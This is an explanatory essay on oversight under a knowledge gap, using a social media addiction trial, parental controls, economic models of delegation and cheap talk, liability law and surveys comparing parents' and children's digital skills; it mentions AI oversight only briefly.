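# Overseeing a technology one understands less well than its users

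## Who oversees whom, and what the overseer lacks

Overseeing a technology means watching what a person, company or system does with it, judging whether something has gone wrong, and correcting it. Overseers, the people with the right or duty to do this, often understand the technology less well than the party they supervise. Parents set rules for apps that their children use every day. Regulators police software whose inner workings they have never seen, and company directors approve plans that only the engineers can follow. More recently, people have begun grading AI systems' answers on subjects the graders never studied. The knowledge gap is the difference between what the overseer and the overseen party know about the matter at hand.

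A 2026 court case gives an ordinary example of this gap. Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian, was suing YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, over harm she says their products did to her as a child. Duffy and Delouya report in *What social media addiction looks like* that she told the Los Angeles jury her mother had set a restriction requiring the mother's password to add any new app to the phone. The restriction did not stop her from using Instagram because the phone was a hand-me-down that had previously had the app on it. Kaley says she used Instagram from age 9 to 13 without her mother knowing.

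The mother, Karen, did not testify in person, but her daughter's lawyers read from her 2025 deposition. When asked whether she thought it was her job to supervise her daughter's social media use, she said she hadn't thought it would be an issue and added, "I only recently learned how to text." According to NTD's *Plaintiff Rests, Defense Begins Presenting Evidence in Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), she also said she did not know that Kaley was on the apps. This seems slightly inconsistent with the password, since a parent who locks downloads is presumably worried about something.

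Almost everything else about the case is in dispute. Meta blames Kaley's troubles on a turbulent home life. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial* that Meta's lawyer referred her to her earlier deposition nearly 20 times because it contradicted some of her answers in court. Most of the contradictions concerned her family and her mental health. The password story depends on Kaley's word, though it is consistent with her mother's ignorance of the apps.

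The password was a simple parental control, software that lets a parent see or limit what a child does on a device or service. Karen had the right to decide, which economists call formal authority, but a nine-year-old had real authority, meaning effective control over what happened.

### Four pairs

Parents, regulators and directors who are baffled by the technology they oversee lack different things, so a technology course is not the right remedy for all of them. An overseer may lack skill in using the product, knowledge of how its makers built it, data about what is happening on it, or time.

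| Overseer and overseen | Skill in use | Internal design | Data about what is happening | Time | Power the overseer still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | Often less than the child's | Almost none, and the child has none either | What the child shows, plus any reports from parental controls | Whatever work and housekeeping leave | House rules, the phone itself, the child's trust |
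| Regulator and company | Easy to acquire | Little, unless the company hands it over | Mostly in the company's hands | Months for each case, with many companies to watch | Demands for information, court action, fines |
| Board and management | Varies by director | Usually little | Mostly what management reports | A limited number of meetings a year | Hiring and dismissing the chief executive, approving budgets |
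| Human judge and AI system | Enough to put a question | Incomplete even among the developers | The answer, and sometimes the written reasoning behind it | Often minutes or less for each answer | Rejecting the answer, retraining the system, switching it off |

The parent's position is unusual because the child did not make the product. Neither of them knows how YouTube picks the next video. The parent has to deal with both a child who is better at using the app and the company that designed it, and a rule aimed at the child may fail because of something the company built. The more skilled person in a family can also be the one with less authority. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) describes a study of families in which the teenagers were the main source of technical support. The parents still checked the teenagers' phones for apps by hand,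 or used control apps to block new ones. The teenagers did not think it their place to do the same to their parents. *Evaluating the Impact of Community Oversight for Managing Mobile Privacy and Security* (2023) attributes such reluctance to family hierarchy, which greater expertise did not overturn. Parents also have the advantage, not listed in the table, of living with the child, so they can notice lost sleep or a change of mood without knowing anything about an app.

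A social media regulator lacks data more than skill in using the services, since any staff member can open an account. In September 2024 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, had to ask some of the world's most popular services, which it supervises, how many Australian children were using them and how they enforced their own age limits. According to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*, the regulator can compel services to supply information, and a court can fine a company up to A$54.6 million for breaking the country's minimum-age law.

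Even the company's records may be incomplete. At Kaley's trial, YouTube produced logs from her account to show that she had spent only a short time there each day. Her lawyer replied that she had often watched while logged out.

A board of directors has better access to information than any regulator, because it can ask management for papers and expect to get them. But directors have trouble knowing which papers to ask for, since most of them work part-time and the people they supervise prepare their reading. The board's main power is to dismiss the chief executive, which directors know is too drastic a way to correct one bad decision about a product.

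When a human judge oversees an AI system, even the system's developers cannot fully explain why it gave a particular answer, because they trained it on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out the irony that organisations bring in AI to do better than human experts, then appoint the same imperfect humans to supervise it. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for methods that would let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable system. The judge can, however, run an AI system a thousand times on questions with known answers, which nobody can do with a child or a chief executive.

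### Knowing how to use it and knowing how to oversee it

Fluency is practical skill in using a technology, such as finding the settings, knowing the features, and completing tasks. Oversight competence is the ability to notice that something is wrong, judge how serious it is, and make a correction take effect. The two overlap, but a person can have either without the other.

Suppose a 15-year-old edits her own videos and knows every privacy setting on her phone. A stranger writes to her, says he is 16 and likes the same bands, and after a week suggests that they talk somewhere more private. She could block him in seconds, but she doesn't because nothing about him seems wrong to her. Her skill with technology doesn't help her judge whether to trust him.

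A restaurant inspector who cannot cook can still check the refrigerator's temperature, notice raw chicken dripping onto the salad, and close the kitchen, even though the chef knows far more about food than he does. He can do this because someone else worked out which temperatures are dangerous and wrote them down, and because the law lets him enter and shut the place. Without those supports, his inability to cook would start to matter. People who oversee technology often have to work without them. For example, there is no settled standard for how much Instagram a 12-year-old should use, as there is for how cold a refrigerator should be.

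Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer of an AI system needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. This applies fairly well to people who oversee other technologies. The overseer can be unsure or even ignorant of some aspects, so long as they know enough to achieve their aims. Sterz and colleagues do assume a minimum, which includes knowing what a stop button is and being able to operate a computer as an ordinary consumer does. A mother who has only recently learned to text may fall below it. Kaley had several accounts on both Instagram and YouTube, and a parent who doesn't know this is possible could check one of them, find nothing alarming, and stop looking.

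Experts can also miss harm to users. Arturo Béjar spent six years working on child-safety tools at Meta, so he knew the product well and knew something of how it worked internally. In August 2026 he testified in a different trial, in which a group of US states accuse Meta of designing its platforms to encourage compulsive use by the young. He told the jury that he had not fully understood the threats to young users until his 14-year-old daughter joined Instagram and strangers began sending her requests for sex. *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram* (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026) also reports that Meta denies wrongdoing and says it has kept improving its tools. Béjar is a critic of his former employer, and his is one family's experience, but it suggests that skill and inside knowledge are no substitute for seeing what happens to users.

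### See, judge, decide, make it stick

Oversight has four steps. The overseer has to see what is happening, judge whether it is bad and how bad, decide what to do, and enforce the decision.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight of AI in nearly the same way, into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In one example, a hospital tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices that the tool has flagged a nonexistent bleed or missed a real one. She judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report.

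Each step can fail in more than one way. For the radiologist to see the error, signs of it must reach her, and she must notice them among everything else on the screen. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate conditions because a missing signal and a tired reader need different remedies. To judge the error, she must read the signs correctly. To intervene, she needs permission, skill and the willingness to act, and the action must be available without taking too much time or money.

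The last step is the easiest to take for granted, because giving an order feels final. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. Karen's password was one of these, at least for Instagram on that phone. She had also taken the steps out of order by deciding on a rule once, in advance, and she seems never to have learned that it had failed. Gaube and colleagues draw oversight as a loop because the overseer has to go back to watching after every intervention to find out what it did.

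In *Child bypassing Screen Time limits by restarting iPhone*, posted to Apple's support forum in July, Rob manning (2025) explained that his son had found a simple way to clear the limits on his apps, and asked how to stop it. The father had seen the problem, judged it and decided what he wanted, but he lacked the fourth step, a way to enforce his decision. One reply pointed him to Apple's instructions and then suggested consequences for the boy, which amounts to relying on a parent's authority where the software had failed.

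The two parents need different help, as do the overseers in the other pairs. Better software might be enough for the father on the forum, while Karen first had to learn that there was something to supervise. A regulator won't get the data a company is withholding by taking a course on social media, and more data will not help a board that has no time to read it. Surveys, usage records, product tests and court files are therefore most useful where they show which of the four steps failed.

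### From parents to companies

The law on who should do the overseeing has changed. In the 1990s, US law gave the job to parents, who were to use filtering tools. Section 230, which Congress added to the Communications Act in 1996, made it national policy to remove obstacles to "blocking and filtering technologies that empower parents". The text, which govinfo publishes as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, also shields companies from liability for offering such tools. In 1998 Congress required internet providers to tell new customers that parental controls were commercially available, but parents still had to find them, pay for them and get them working. That year Congress also tried to make commercial websites criminally liable for exposing minors to harmful material, but the courts blocked that law.

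In the 2020s governments began to put duties on the companies themselves, through laws such as Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 and Britain's of 2023. Australia's government now expects services to take reasonable steps to keep users safe and to keep children away from pornography, including by estimating or verifying users' ages.

Minimum-age laws came next. Since 10 December 2025 Australia has required the larger social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Platforms that fail to do so risk a fine, but neither children who get round the rule nor their parents face a penalty. Perrino (2026) reports in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* that by October 2026 seven countries had put bans into effect and more than 60 were formally exploring restrictions. The European Union was considering a proposal to bar under-13s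 and restrict under-15s. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or oppose a full ban, and Perrino sees more interest worldwide in requiring safer design than in keeping children out. The British government announced a ban in June 2026 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s*, 2026), and the minimum age is due to rise to 16 in May 2027 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Childhood first*, 2026).

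## Economic and political theory of supervising someone who knows more

A minimum-age law for apps moves a decision from families to legislators, who often know less about the apps than the children. Economists and political scientists have long studied when the less informed side should decide, though they were thinking of bosses, financial advisers and government agencies. Their models are simple enough that one can usually identify which assumption fails when the better-informed side is a child or a technology company.

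### Formal and real authority

People with the right to decide often sign whatever their subordinates put in front of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a model to explain why this can be sensible. In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. They choose from at least three, which all look the same until someone investigates, and at least one would turn out very badly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. More effort raises the chance of learning everything, but either of them may still learn nothing.

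A superior who has learned the facts picks the project she likes best. If she has learned nothing, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, even though she knows it is his own favourite, because choosing for herself risks picking a bad project. He therefore has real authority over the choice, while she keeps formal authority.

A superior has reason to approve a better-informed subordinate's proposal only if their interests overlap. Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's preferred option is, on average, better for the superior than doing nothing.

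A manager who supervises more closely is more likely to overrule her subordinate, which gives him less reason to investigate. Suppose the best project is worth 100 to a manager, and her engineer's favourite is worth 90 to her on average. She has a 20% chance of learning the facts and he has an 80% chance. She can expect 20 from the times she knows what to do and 57.6 from the times only he does (0.8 × 0.8 × 90), for a total of 77.6. If she works harder and raises her chance to 60%, and he slackens to 40%, her total falls to 74.4, before counting her extra hours. If his favourite were worth only 50 to her, the same change would raise her total from 52 to 68. Close supervision can therefore leave a manager worse off, and this is more likely when she and her subordinate mostly agree.

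Aghion and Tirole distinguish overseeing someone's choice of project from ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and more checking always improves behaviour. Parents do both. Enforcing a ban on a particular app is monitoring, while working out which of a dozen new games would be good for a child is closer to choosing a project, and a child who expects a "no" has little reason to look for a good game.

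Having authority can also leave a superior less informed. In the model, a subordinate who could make his superior's investigation easier will keep quiet if their interests are far apart, because she would use what she learned to overrule him. An agent she cannot overrule, by contrast, always gains from her being better informed. A 14-year-old may not show her father a creepy message because she risks losing the app it arrived on. With enough trust, however, a subordinate may tell his superior more than an independent agent would.

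A superior who is short of time also loses real authority. Aghion and Tirole show that she is more likely to approve a proposal unread when she has many subordinates or when the decision is urgent. They mention company directors who get involved only when the documents arrive, and who then usually have to approve the annual report. Sharing the job among several superiors can make matters worse, since each gets only part of the benefit of checking and may leave it to the others, as can easily happen with two parents or two government departments.

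One compromise is to let the subordinate act without permission but keep the right to stop him afterwards. Because stopping a project already under way is disruptive, the superior does it only when the stakes are high. Most families and most technology regulators work this way. But the arrangement depends on the superior finding out what the subordinate is doing, and Kaley's mother apparently did not find out for four years.

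The model fits children badly in one respect. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate knows when he is ignorant, and he would rather admit it and recommend doing nothing than propose a project blindly. A ten-year-old may be sure that an app is fine. He has real authority because he can work the phone, even though he hasn't learned what his mother would need to know.

A platform company's interests may differ from those of its users. A design that keeps children scrolling at midnight may be the company's favourite project and worse for the children than no app at all. In that case, an uninformed overseer should not approve it just because the company knows more. Aghion and Tirole consider a similar case in a footnote. The superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful projects, and then let the subordinate choose among the rest. This works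 if the superior can check the evidence. Laws that require companies to submit risk assessments rely on much the same idea.

### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

An overseer who lacks information can ask an expert for it, but the expert may have his own interest in what she decides. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much she can learn from such an expert when he faces no penalty for lying and she cannot check what he says. He never tells her exactly what he knows, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. He can be more precise the closer their interests are.

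*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applied the standard example to financial advisers who earn commission, but it also works for a family. Suppose a mother has to decide how freely her son may use a new app, on a scale from 0, not at all, to 1, the most freedom that could be right. The right amount, x, depends on what happens on the app, which he knows and she doesn't. As far as she can tell, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her loss is the square of the distance between her decision and x, so one large mistake hurts more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. The son wants a bit more freedom than is right, so his ideal is x + b, where b is his bias.

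If the mother decides alone, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12 (about 0.083). If she lets her son decide, he always picks x + b, and she loses b squared each time.

Now suppose b is 0.1 and she asks his advice. If she believed whatever he told her, he would say 0.4 when the truth was 0.3. Expecting this, she would subtract 0.1, and he would start adding 0.2. She therefore can't rely on an exact figure from him, but she can rely on a vaguer report. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", with the line between them at 0.3. She picks the middle of the range he names, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the truth is exactly 0.3, the son wants 0.4, which is halfway between her two choices, so he doesn't care which word he uses. He prefers "low" if the truth is lower and "high" if it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. Her average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12, or about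 0.031.

Adding a third word would not help. The son always wants more than the truth, so each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4, or he would be tempted to exaggerate into the next one. Three such ranges do not fit between 0 and 1. Once b reaches 0.25, not even two fit, and she learns nothing from what he says.

The table gives the mother's average loss for several biases. The last column gives her loss when the son may choose freely up to a cap of 1 − b.

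| Son's bias (b) | Mother decides alone | Mother acts on his best advice | Son decides | Son decides, up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 (he conveys nothing) | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.083 (he conveys nothing) | 0.160 | 0.075 |

At a bias of 0.1, the mother loses about a third as much by letting the son decide as by acting on his advice. His decision is always slightly too generous, but it uses everything he knows. If she keeps the decision and asks him, she can believe him only when he is vague. At a bias of 0.27 she can't believe anything he says, but she is still better off letting him decide.

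If his bias is 0.4, she should not let him decide. He would use his knowledge to hit the wrong target every time, and her guess of 0.5 would on average land closer to the right one. Her average loss from ignorance is 0.083 whatever he wants, while the loss from his bias grows with the square of the bias. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.29. An ignorant overseer should therefore hand the decision to an expert who wants nearly the same thing, but not to one who wants something very different.

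Dessein reached a similar conclusion for a wider class of cases in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). An overseer should delegate when the conflict of interest is small compared with her own uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because an expert who fears a veto will propose what he thinks she will approve, and some of his knowledge goes unused. A parent who insists on approving every download has this kind of veto, which probably makes more sense against a company selling to children than against a sensible 16-year-old.

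A cap does better than a veto here. With a bias of 0.4, the mother can let her son choose anything up to 0.6. He will choose the cap most of the time, but when the right answer is below 0.2 he will choose something lower, and her average loss falls to 0.075. She can set the cap without knowing anything about the app, although, as Ottaviani points out, she does need to know how biased her son is. Limits on screen time or spending work roughly like this.

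All this assumes that the expert knows x, so fluency with a technology is not in itself a reason to delegate. Suppose the son is fluent with the app but has no better idea than his mother of how dangerous the strangers on it are. With a bias of 0.1 he will pick 0.6, and her average loss will be about 0.093, which is higher than if she had guessed.

Whether a regulator should delegate a decision to a company also depends on the company's freedom to choose what it learns. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who can investigate what is good for himself, what is good for the decision-maker, or both. If the expert gets to decide, he learns only what serves him. If he has to persuade the decision-maker instead, she will discount advice based on such one-sided research, and under some conditions this gives him a reason to collect information that is equally useful to both. She then does better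 to take his advice than to delegate. A platform free to set its own rules has a strong reason to measure how long children stay on it, and less reason to measure how they sleep. A regulator who keeps the decision and ignores engagement figures might get the platform to measure sleep as well.

An overseer can still learn something from an expert with a large bias by asking for a comparison. Wolitzky's MIT graduate lecture *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, the buyer wants at most one, and the seller doesn't mind which she buys. If he told her that both were excellent, she would ignore him. But he has no reason to lie about which is better, and his answer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, so both gain. Similarly, a mother might get a more honest answer from her son by asking which of two games has nastier players than by asking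 whether one of them is safe. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because it depends on the seller not caring which good he sells. The mother's question may fail for the same reason if her son's friends all play one of the games.

Companies also address millions of parents at once, some more trusting than others. Ottaviani added naive listeners to his model, who do exactly as the adviser recommends. If the adviser can't tell them apart from the sceptics, he exaggerates by b ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of sceptics. With a bias of 0.1 and an audience that is half sceptical, he overstates by 0.2. The sceptics work out the truth and lose nothing. The naive lose 0.04, four times as much as if everyone had been naive, because the adviser exaggerates more to make up for the sceptics' discounting. If this holds for a company's safety page, the parents who know least about technology are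 the ones misled, and teaching some parents to read it critically could leave the others worse off.

Overseers may also pass the decision to a go-between, such as an older cousin who plays the same games. In *Delegation in Teams*, Arve and Honryo (2025) asked which member of an informed group should have the final say. People share more information with someone whose preferences are close to their own, but if that person is biased, the decisions will be too. A 19-year-old cousin may hear things a mother won't, but he may also think a 12-year-old can handle anything.

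### Setting informed parties against each other

An overseer who cannot trust any single expert may still be able to rely on two who want opposite things. The classic paper on this is Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), which concerns facts that the parties can hide but cannot falsify, for instance because someone could check the documents.

Under that assumption, even one interested party may reveal everything to a sceptical listener. Imagine ten app companies, each of which knows how often strangers contact its young users. The company with the safest app publishes its figure. The next safest then has a reason to publish too, because parents would otherwise group it with the worse ones. This continues until only the company with the most dangerous app has published nothing, and parents can infer that its app is the worst. But this requires parents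 to know that the figure exists and to treat its absence as a bad sign, and both take some knowledge of the business.

Competition can make up for an overseer's lack of knowledge. If, for every missing fact, someone would gain by producing it, the overseer only has to listen. The jurors in Kaley's case did not need to know how YouTube records viewing time, because her lawyer had good reason to tell them what was missing from the company's logs. Some researchers hope that AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, will work the same way.

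In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Unlike in Milgrom and Roberts's setting, the experts are free to lie. She never gains by consulting the second expert if both are biased in the same direction, but she always does if they are biased in opposite directions, and she may learn the whole truth if they can rebut each other. A legislator who hears from YouTube and then from Meta about a minimum age has probably heard from the same side twice. So has a parent who asks her daughter about an app and then reads its maker's safety publications, since both want the girl to use it.

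Even rivals may collude. Wolitzky describes a way to get the truth from two advisers who both know it. They report separately, and if their reports differ, the decision-maker does something both would hate. Neither gains by lying as long as he expects the other to be honest. Parents use a version of this when they question two brothers in separate rooms. It fails if the brothers have agreed on a story, because the parent then hears two matching reports and has no sign that anything is wrong. Companies in the same industry can coordinate more easily, through trade associations and shared lobbyists. An overseer without expertise would struggle to notice, because she was relying on their disagreements to know where to look.

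In practice, people can lie, but lying has a cost. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases between models in which lying is impossible and those in which it costs nothing. An overseer can use this cost. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, proposed that a fine should depend on whether someone can produce evidence that is cheap for those who behaved well and expensive for those who did not. A company that tested its age checks every week for a year can hand over the records in an afternoon, whereas one that never tested them would have to forge a year of results. Even if the regulator cannot spot a good forgery, the company has little reason to forge results if doing so costs nearly as much as testing.

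### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that the US Congress relied more on "fire alarms" than on "police patrols" to supervise federal agencies. In a police patrol, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, which it seldom did. Fire alarms are rules that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency is doing, complain about it and take it to court, so legislators can wait for a complaint. Many scholars in the early 1980s thought that Congress was neglecting its duty to supervise agencies, but in McCubbins and Schwartz's view they were looking only for police patrols.

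McCubbins and Schwartz thought relying on complaints was a sensible use of a legislator's time. Legislators who patrol for violations spend many hours on conduct that nobody minds, and they miss any violation outside their sample. Complaints concern matters that somebody cares about, and the people complaining do much of the work. Complaints also suit an overseer who doesn't understand the technology, because someone else notices the problem. A member of parliament doesn't need to know how a recommendation system works to see that 400 parents have written to her about the same one.

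Oversight still requires someone to respond, and Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists knew a good deal about the procedures Congress uses to control agencies but far less about when an individual legislator will choose to step in. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, described a field divided between scholars who thought that delegating power to experts meant giving it up and others who thought that oversight was enough to prevent this. Supporting the second view, Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do. Unlike agencies, social media companies do not depend on Congress for their budgets and legal powers, so a hearing may influence them less.

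Fire alarms fail when victims don't realize that someone has harmed them or have a reason not to report it. A 15-year-old who believes the stranger messaging her is a 16-year-old boy doesn't know there is anything to report. A nine-year-old with a secret account can't complain about what she sees there without admitting that she has one.

Other harms are invisible to each victim because they show up only in averages. Suppose a new feature raises the share of an app's teenage users who sleep badly from 20% to 22%. Among a million teenagers that makes 20,000 extra bad sleepers, and neither they nor their parents can know that they would otherwise have slept well. Detecting the change requires records on many users, which usually only the company has. Sometimes a whistleblower inside the company sees the figures and raises the alarm on the victims' behalf. Otherwise the overseer has to patrol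 for such harms rather than wait for complaints.

False alarms are a smaller problem, but they most affect the overseer who knows least. A complaint is a kind of advice, and the person making it may have an interest in the outcome. A company might report a competitor's harmless feature, or a campaign group might exaggerate. An overseer who can't judge the complaints herself has to investigate them all or respond to the loudest.

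### Liability against regulation

Courts can leave the technical judgement to the company and make it pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a check on messages from strangers would cost a company $1 million and prevent $3 million of harm. If the company expects to pay for all of that harm, it will add the check without being ordered to. To get the same result, a regulator would have to know both figures, or write a rule too strict for some companies and too lax for others.

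*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two on four grounds. Liability looks better when the company knows more about the risk than the authorities do. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases in which somebody has been hurt, while a regulator has to watch everyone. Regulation looks better when a company could not pay for the harm it might do, or when its victims are unlikely to sue.

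Social media companies know far more about their products than any authority does, and the largest could pay enormous damages. But many victims will never sue, for the same reasons they don't complain, and those who do must prove what caused the harm, which Meta disputed in Kaley's case. Liability may also discourage a company from finding out what its products do, since an internal study of harm could be shown to a jury. That would weaken the knowledge advantage on which the argument for liability depends.

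Smaller companies may lack the money to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that cannot pay in full what a court might order. For example, a start-up with $2 million in assets might have a chat app with a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, so a $100,000 safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth buying. But the company can lose only the $2 million it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $20,000, and it will skip the safeguard if it cares only about money. Owners can deliberately make this worse by borrowing against everything the company owns, so that lenders are paid before victims.

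Shavell (2005) returned to the problem and studied two remedies. The law can require anyone taking up a risky activity to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy liability insurance. Both would be awkward for apps. An asset requirement would keep out harmless newcomers along with dangerous ones, and an insurer would need to judge how risky an app was before setting a premium. The regulator was unable to make that judgment, but an insurer would at least have a financial incentive to make it well.

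Victims who don't sue and companies that can't pay both reduce the damages a company expects to pay, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) argued in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that in most cases they affect prevention differently. The remedies also differ. If only one victim in four sues a rich company, a court can in principle restore the company's incentive to prevent harm by awarding each victim who sues four times the harm. Larger awards make no difference to a company that already can't pay.

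*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. The regulator gets some rules wrong because it lacks information, and the courts miss some of the harm. A basic rule for everyone can constrain companies that would never be sued or could not pay damages, while the threat of damages pushes better-informed companies to do more than the rule requires.

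### The chance of being caught

Fines and damages both depend on the same arithmetic. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule.

"Detection" here has to include seeing the conduct, recognising it as a violation and enforcing the penalty. Suppose a company would gain $3 million by sending notifications to children at night, and the fine is $50 million. A competent regulator sees such conduct half the time, recognises half of what it sees as a violation, and wins 40% of the resulting cases. The chance of a fine is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. The expected fine of $5 million exceeds the gain, so the company obeys.

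If the regulator's staff don't know how notifications work, they might see as many screens and have equally good lawyers but recognise only one violation in ten. The chance of a fine then drops to 2% and the expected fine to $1 million, so the company breaks the rule. To restore the incentive to comply without better staff, the legislature would have to raise the fine above $150 million.

A large maximum fine can therefore deter less than it appears to. Australia's maximum fine for breaking its minimum-age law is A$54.6 million. If a company expects to pay that half the time, the fine outweighs a gain of up to A$27.3 million. If it expects to pay once in 20 times, the fine outweighs a gain of only about A$2.7 million.

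An overseer who doesn't understand the technology will also penalize some companies that obey the rules, which further weakens deterrence. A company's incentive to obey depends on how much obeying lowers its chance of a fine. Suppose a confused regulator fines 10% of companies that break the rule and 6% of those that obey it. Obeying lowers the chance of a $50 million fine by only four percentage points, which is worth $2 million, less than the $3 million the company in the example gains by breaking the rule. Raising the fine would restore the incentive, but it would also increase the penalties for companies that had done nothing wrong.

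The same calculation applies at home, with some differences. A mother who checks only the Instagram account she knows about is unlikely to find out what her daughter does on a second one, and she may be tempted to compensate with a heavier punishment, such as taking the phone for a month. But that punishment also gives the daughter a strong reason not to tell her mother about a threatening message if doing so would reveal the second account.

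## Surveys of what parents and children know

In the example of the mother asking for advice, the son knew how risky the app was and she didn't. Researchers have tested whether real families are like this, but they have measured three different things: whether parents feel less skilled than their children, whether children do better in tests, and whether parents know what their children do online. The answers can differ within one family. For example, a father who is bad with phones may still know every app his daughter uses.

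### Who feels more skilled

Ouders & Onderwijs, a Dutch parents' organisation, surveys parents every year. Nearly a thousand took part in the survey for its *De Staat van de Ouder 2026* (2026), which asked whether they agreed that "my child has better digital skills than I do". The organisation's *Digital skills* (2026) reports that more than half of those with a child at secondary school felt that the child was more skilled than they were. Many parents also wanted more skills so that they could help.

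For *Parental Media Literacy* (2025), a study for the government's technology department (DSIT), the polling company Ipsos held 15 focus groups and ten interviews with British parents of children aged 7 to 17. Children often showed their parents how to use new apps, features and security settings. Even one parent whom Ipsos had put in the more skilled group said it "bothers me that they teach me what to do online". But parents also thought that children who were good with the technology might be poor at recognising risks. When parents say that their children are more skilled, they may mainly mean that the children are more fluent in using the technology.

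Ipsos had sorted the parents by how confident they said they were, but DSIT warns that people's ratings of their own critical skills may not match their ability. Parents who are confident with technology may also still find supervision hard. In *Balancing risk and reward*, a study for the Australian regulator eSafety, Burton, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,454 children aged 10 to 17 and a parent of each. Of the parents, 64% felt confident using new apps and devices and 58% found it challenging to keep their child safe online, so at least 22% must have felt both.

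### Who does better in a test

The American writer Marc Prensky popularised the term "digital natives" in 2001 for people who had grown up with computers. He called older people "digital immigrants", who might learn the language but would always have an accent. If growing up with computers were enough to make people skilled at using them, children should do better than their parents in a test of digital skills.

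Van Oosten, Korderijnk and colleagues (2025) gave 2,417 Dutch people aged 10 to 94 the same 31 questions on subjects such as passwords, online shopping and AI, so children's answers can be compared with adults'. *Digitale Competentie van Nederlanders op basis van vaardigheden, kennis en prestatie* also included practical tasks, one of which was to pick out the AI-generated pictures from a set of four.

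| Age | Average number of knowledge questions right, out of 31 | Share who correctly identified the AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 18.8 | 42% |
| 15–18 | 22.5 | 59% |
| 19–25 | 24.6 | 80% |
| 26–40 | 24.1 | 71% |
| 41–65 | 21.7 | 40% |
| 66 and over | 17.8 | 25% |

The youngest children knew only slightly more than the pensioners. Most parents of a 12-year-old are probably between 26 and 65, and both age groups in that range did better than the youngest children on the knowledge questions. A 16-year-old's parents are more likely to be over 40, and the teenagers outscored that age group by less than one question out of 31. Their lead in spotting AI pictures was much larger. The parents who felt overtaken once their children reached secondary school may therefore have been right.

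People aged 19 to 25 did best. They grew up with the internet, so the idea of digital natives may be partly right, but 12-year-olds grew up with it too. The younger children probably did worse partly because they have less experience of life, especially of handling money. Only 63% of those aged 10 to 14 recognised a phishing email, a message that tries to trick people into giving away passwords or bank details, compared with 93% of the whole sample. About a third of teenagers knew which logo to click to check whether a Dutch online shop was safe, compared with more than half of people aged 26 to 65.

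The test covered several things that adults do more often than children, such as shopping and dealing with the government. Questions about Roblox or Discord might have reversed the result. Van Oosten and colleagues also compared age groups rather than members of the same family, and many people aged 41 to 65 have no child at home. They have not yet checked how reliable the practical tasks are, and the picture test had only one task.

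The study also shows why self-ratings can't replace a test. People rated themselves 4.6 out of 5 on average for knowing what not to share online, but only 37% could say which photos require someone's permission before posting. That percentage was almost the same at every age.

Livingstone, Stoilova and Rahali report a similar problem among teenagers in *Realising children's rights in the digital age* (2023), which brings together the results of ySKILLS, a European research project on the digital skills of 12- to 17-year-olds. Boys reported better skills at finding and judging information, and girls reported better communication skills, but the two did equally well on practical tasks. Asking parents and children to rate themselves could produce a gap between generations in the same way, if teenagers are more inclined to boast or their parents to be modest.

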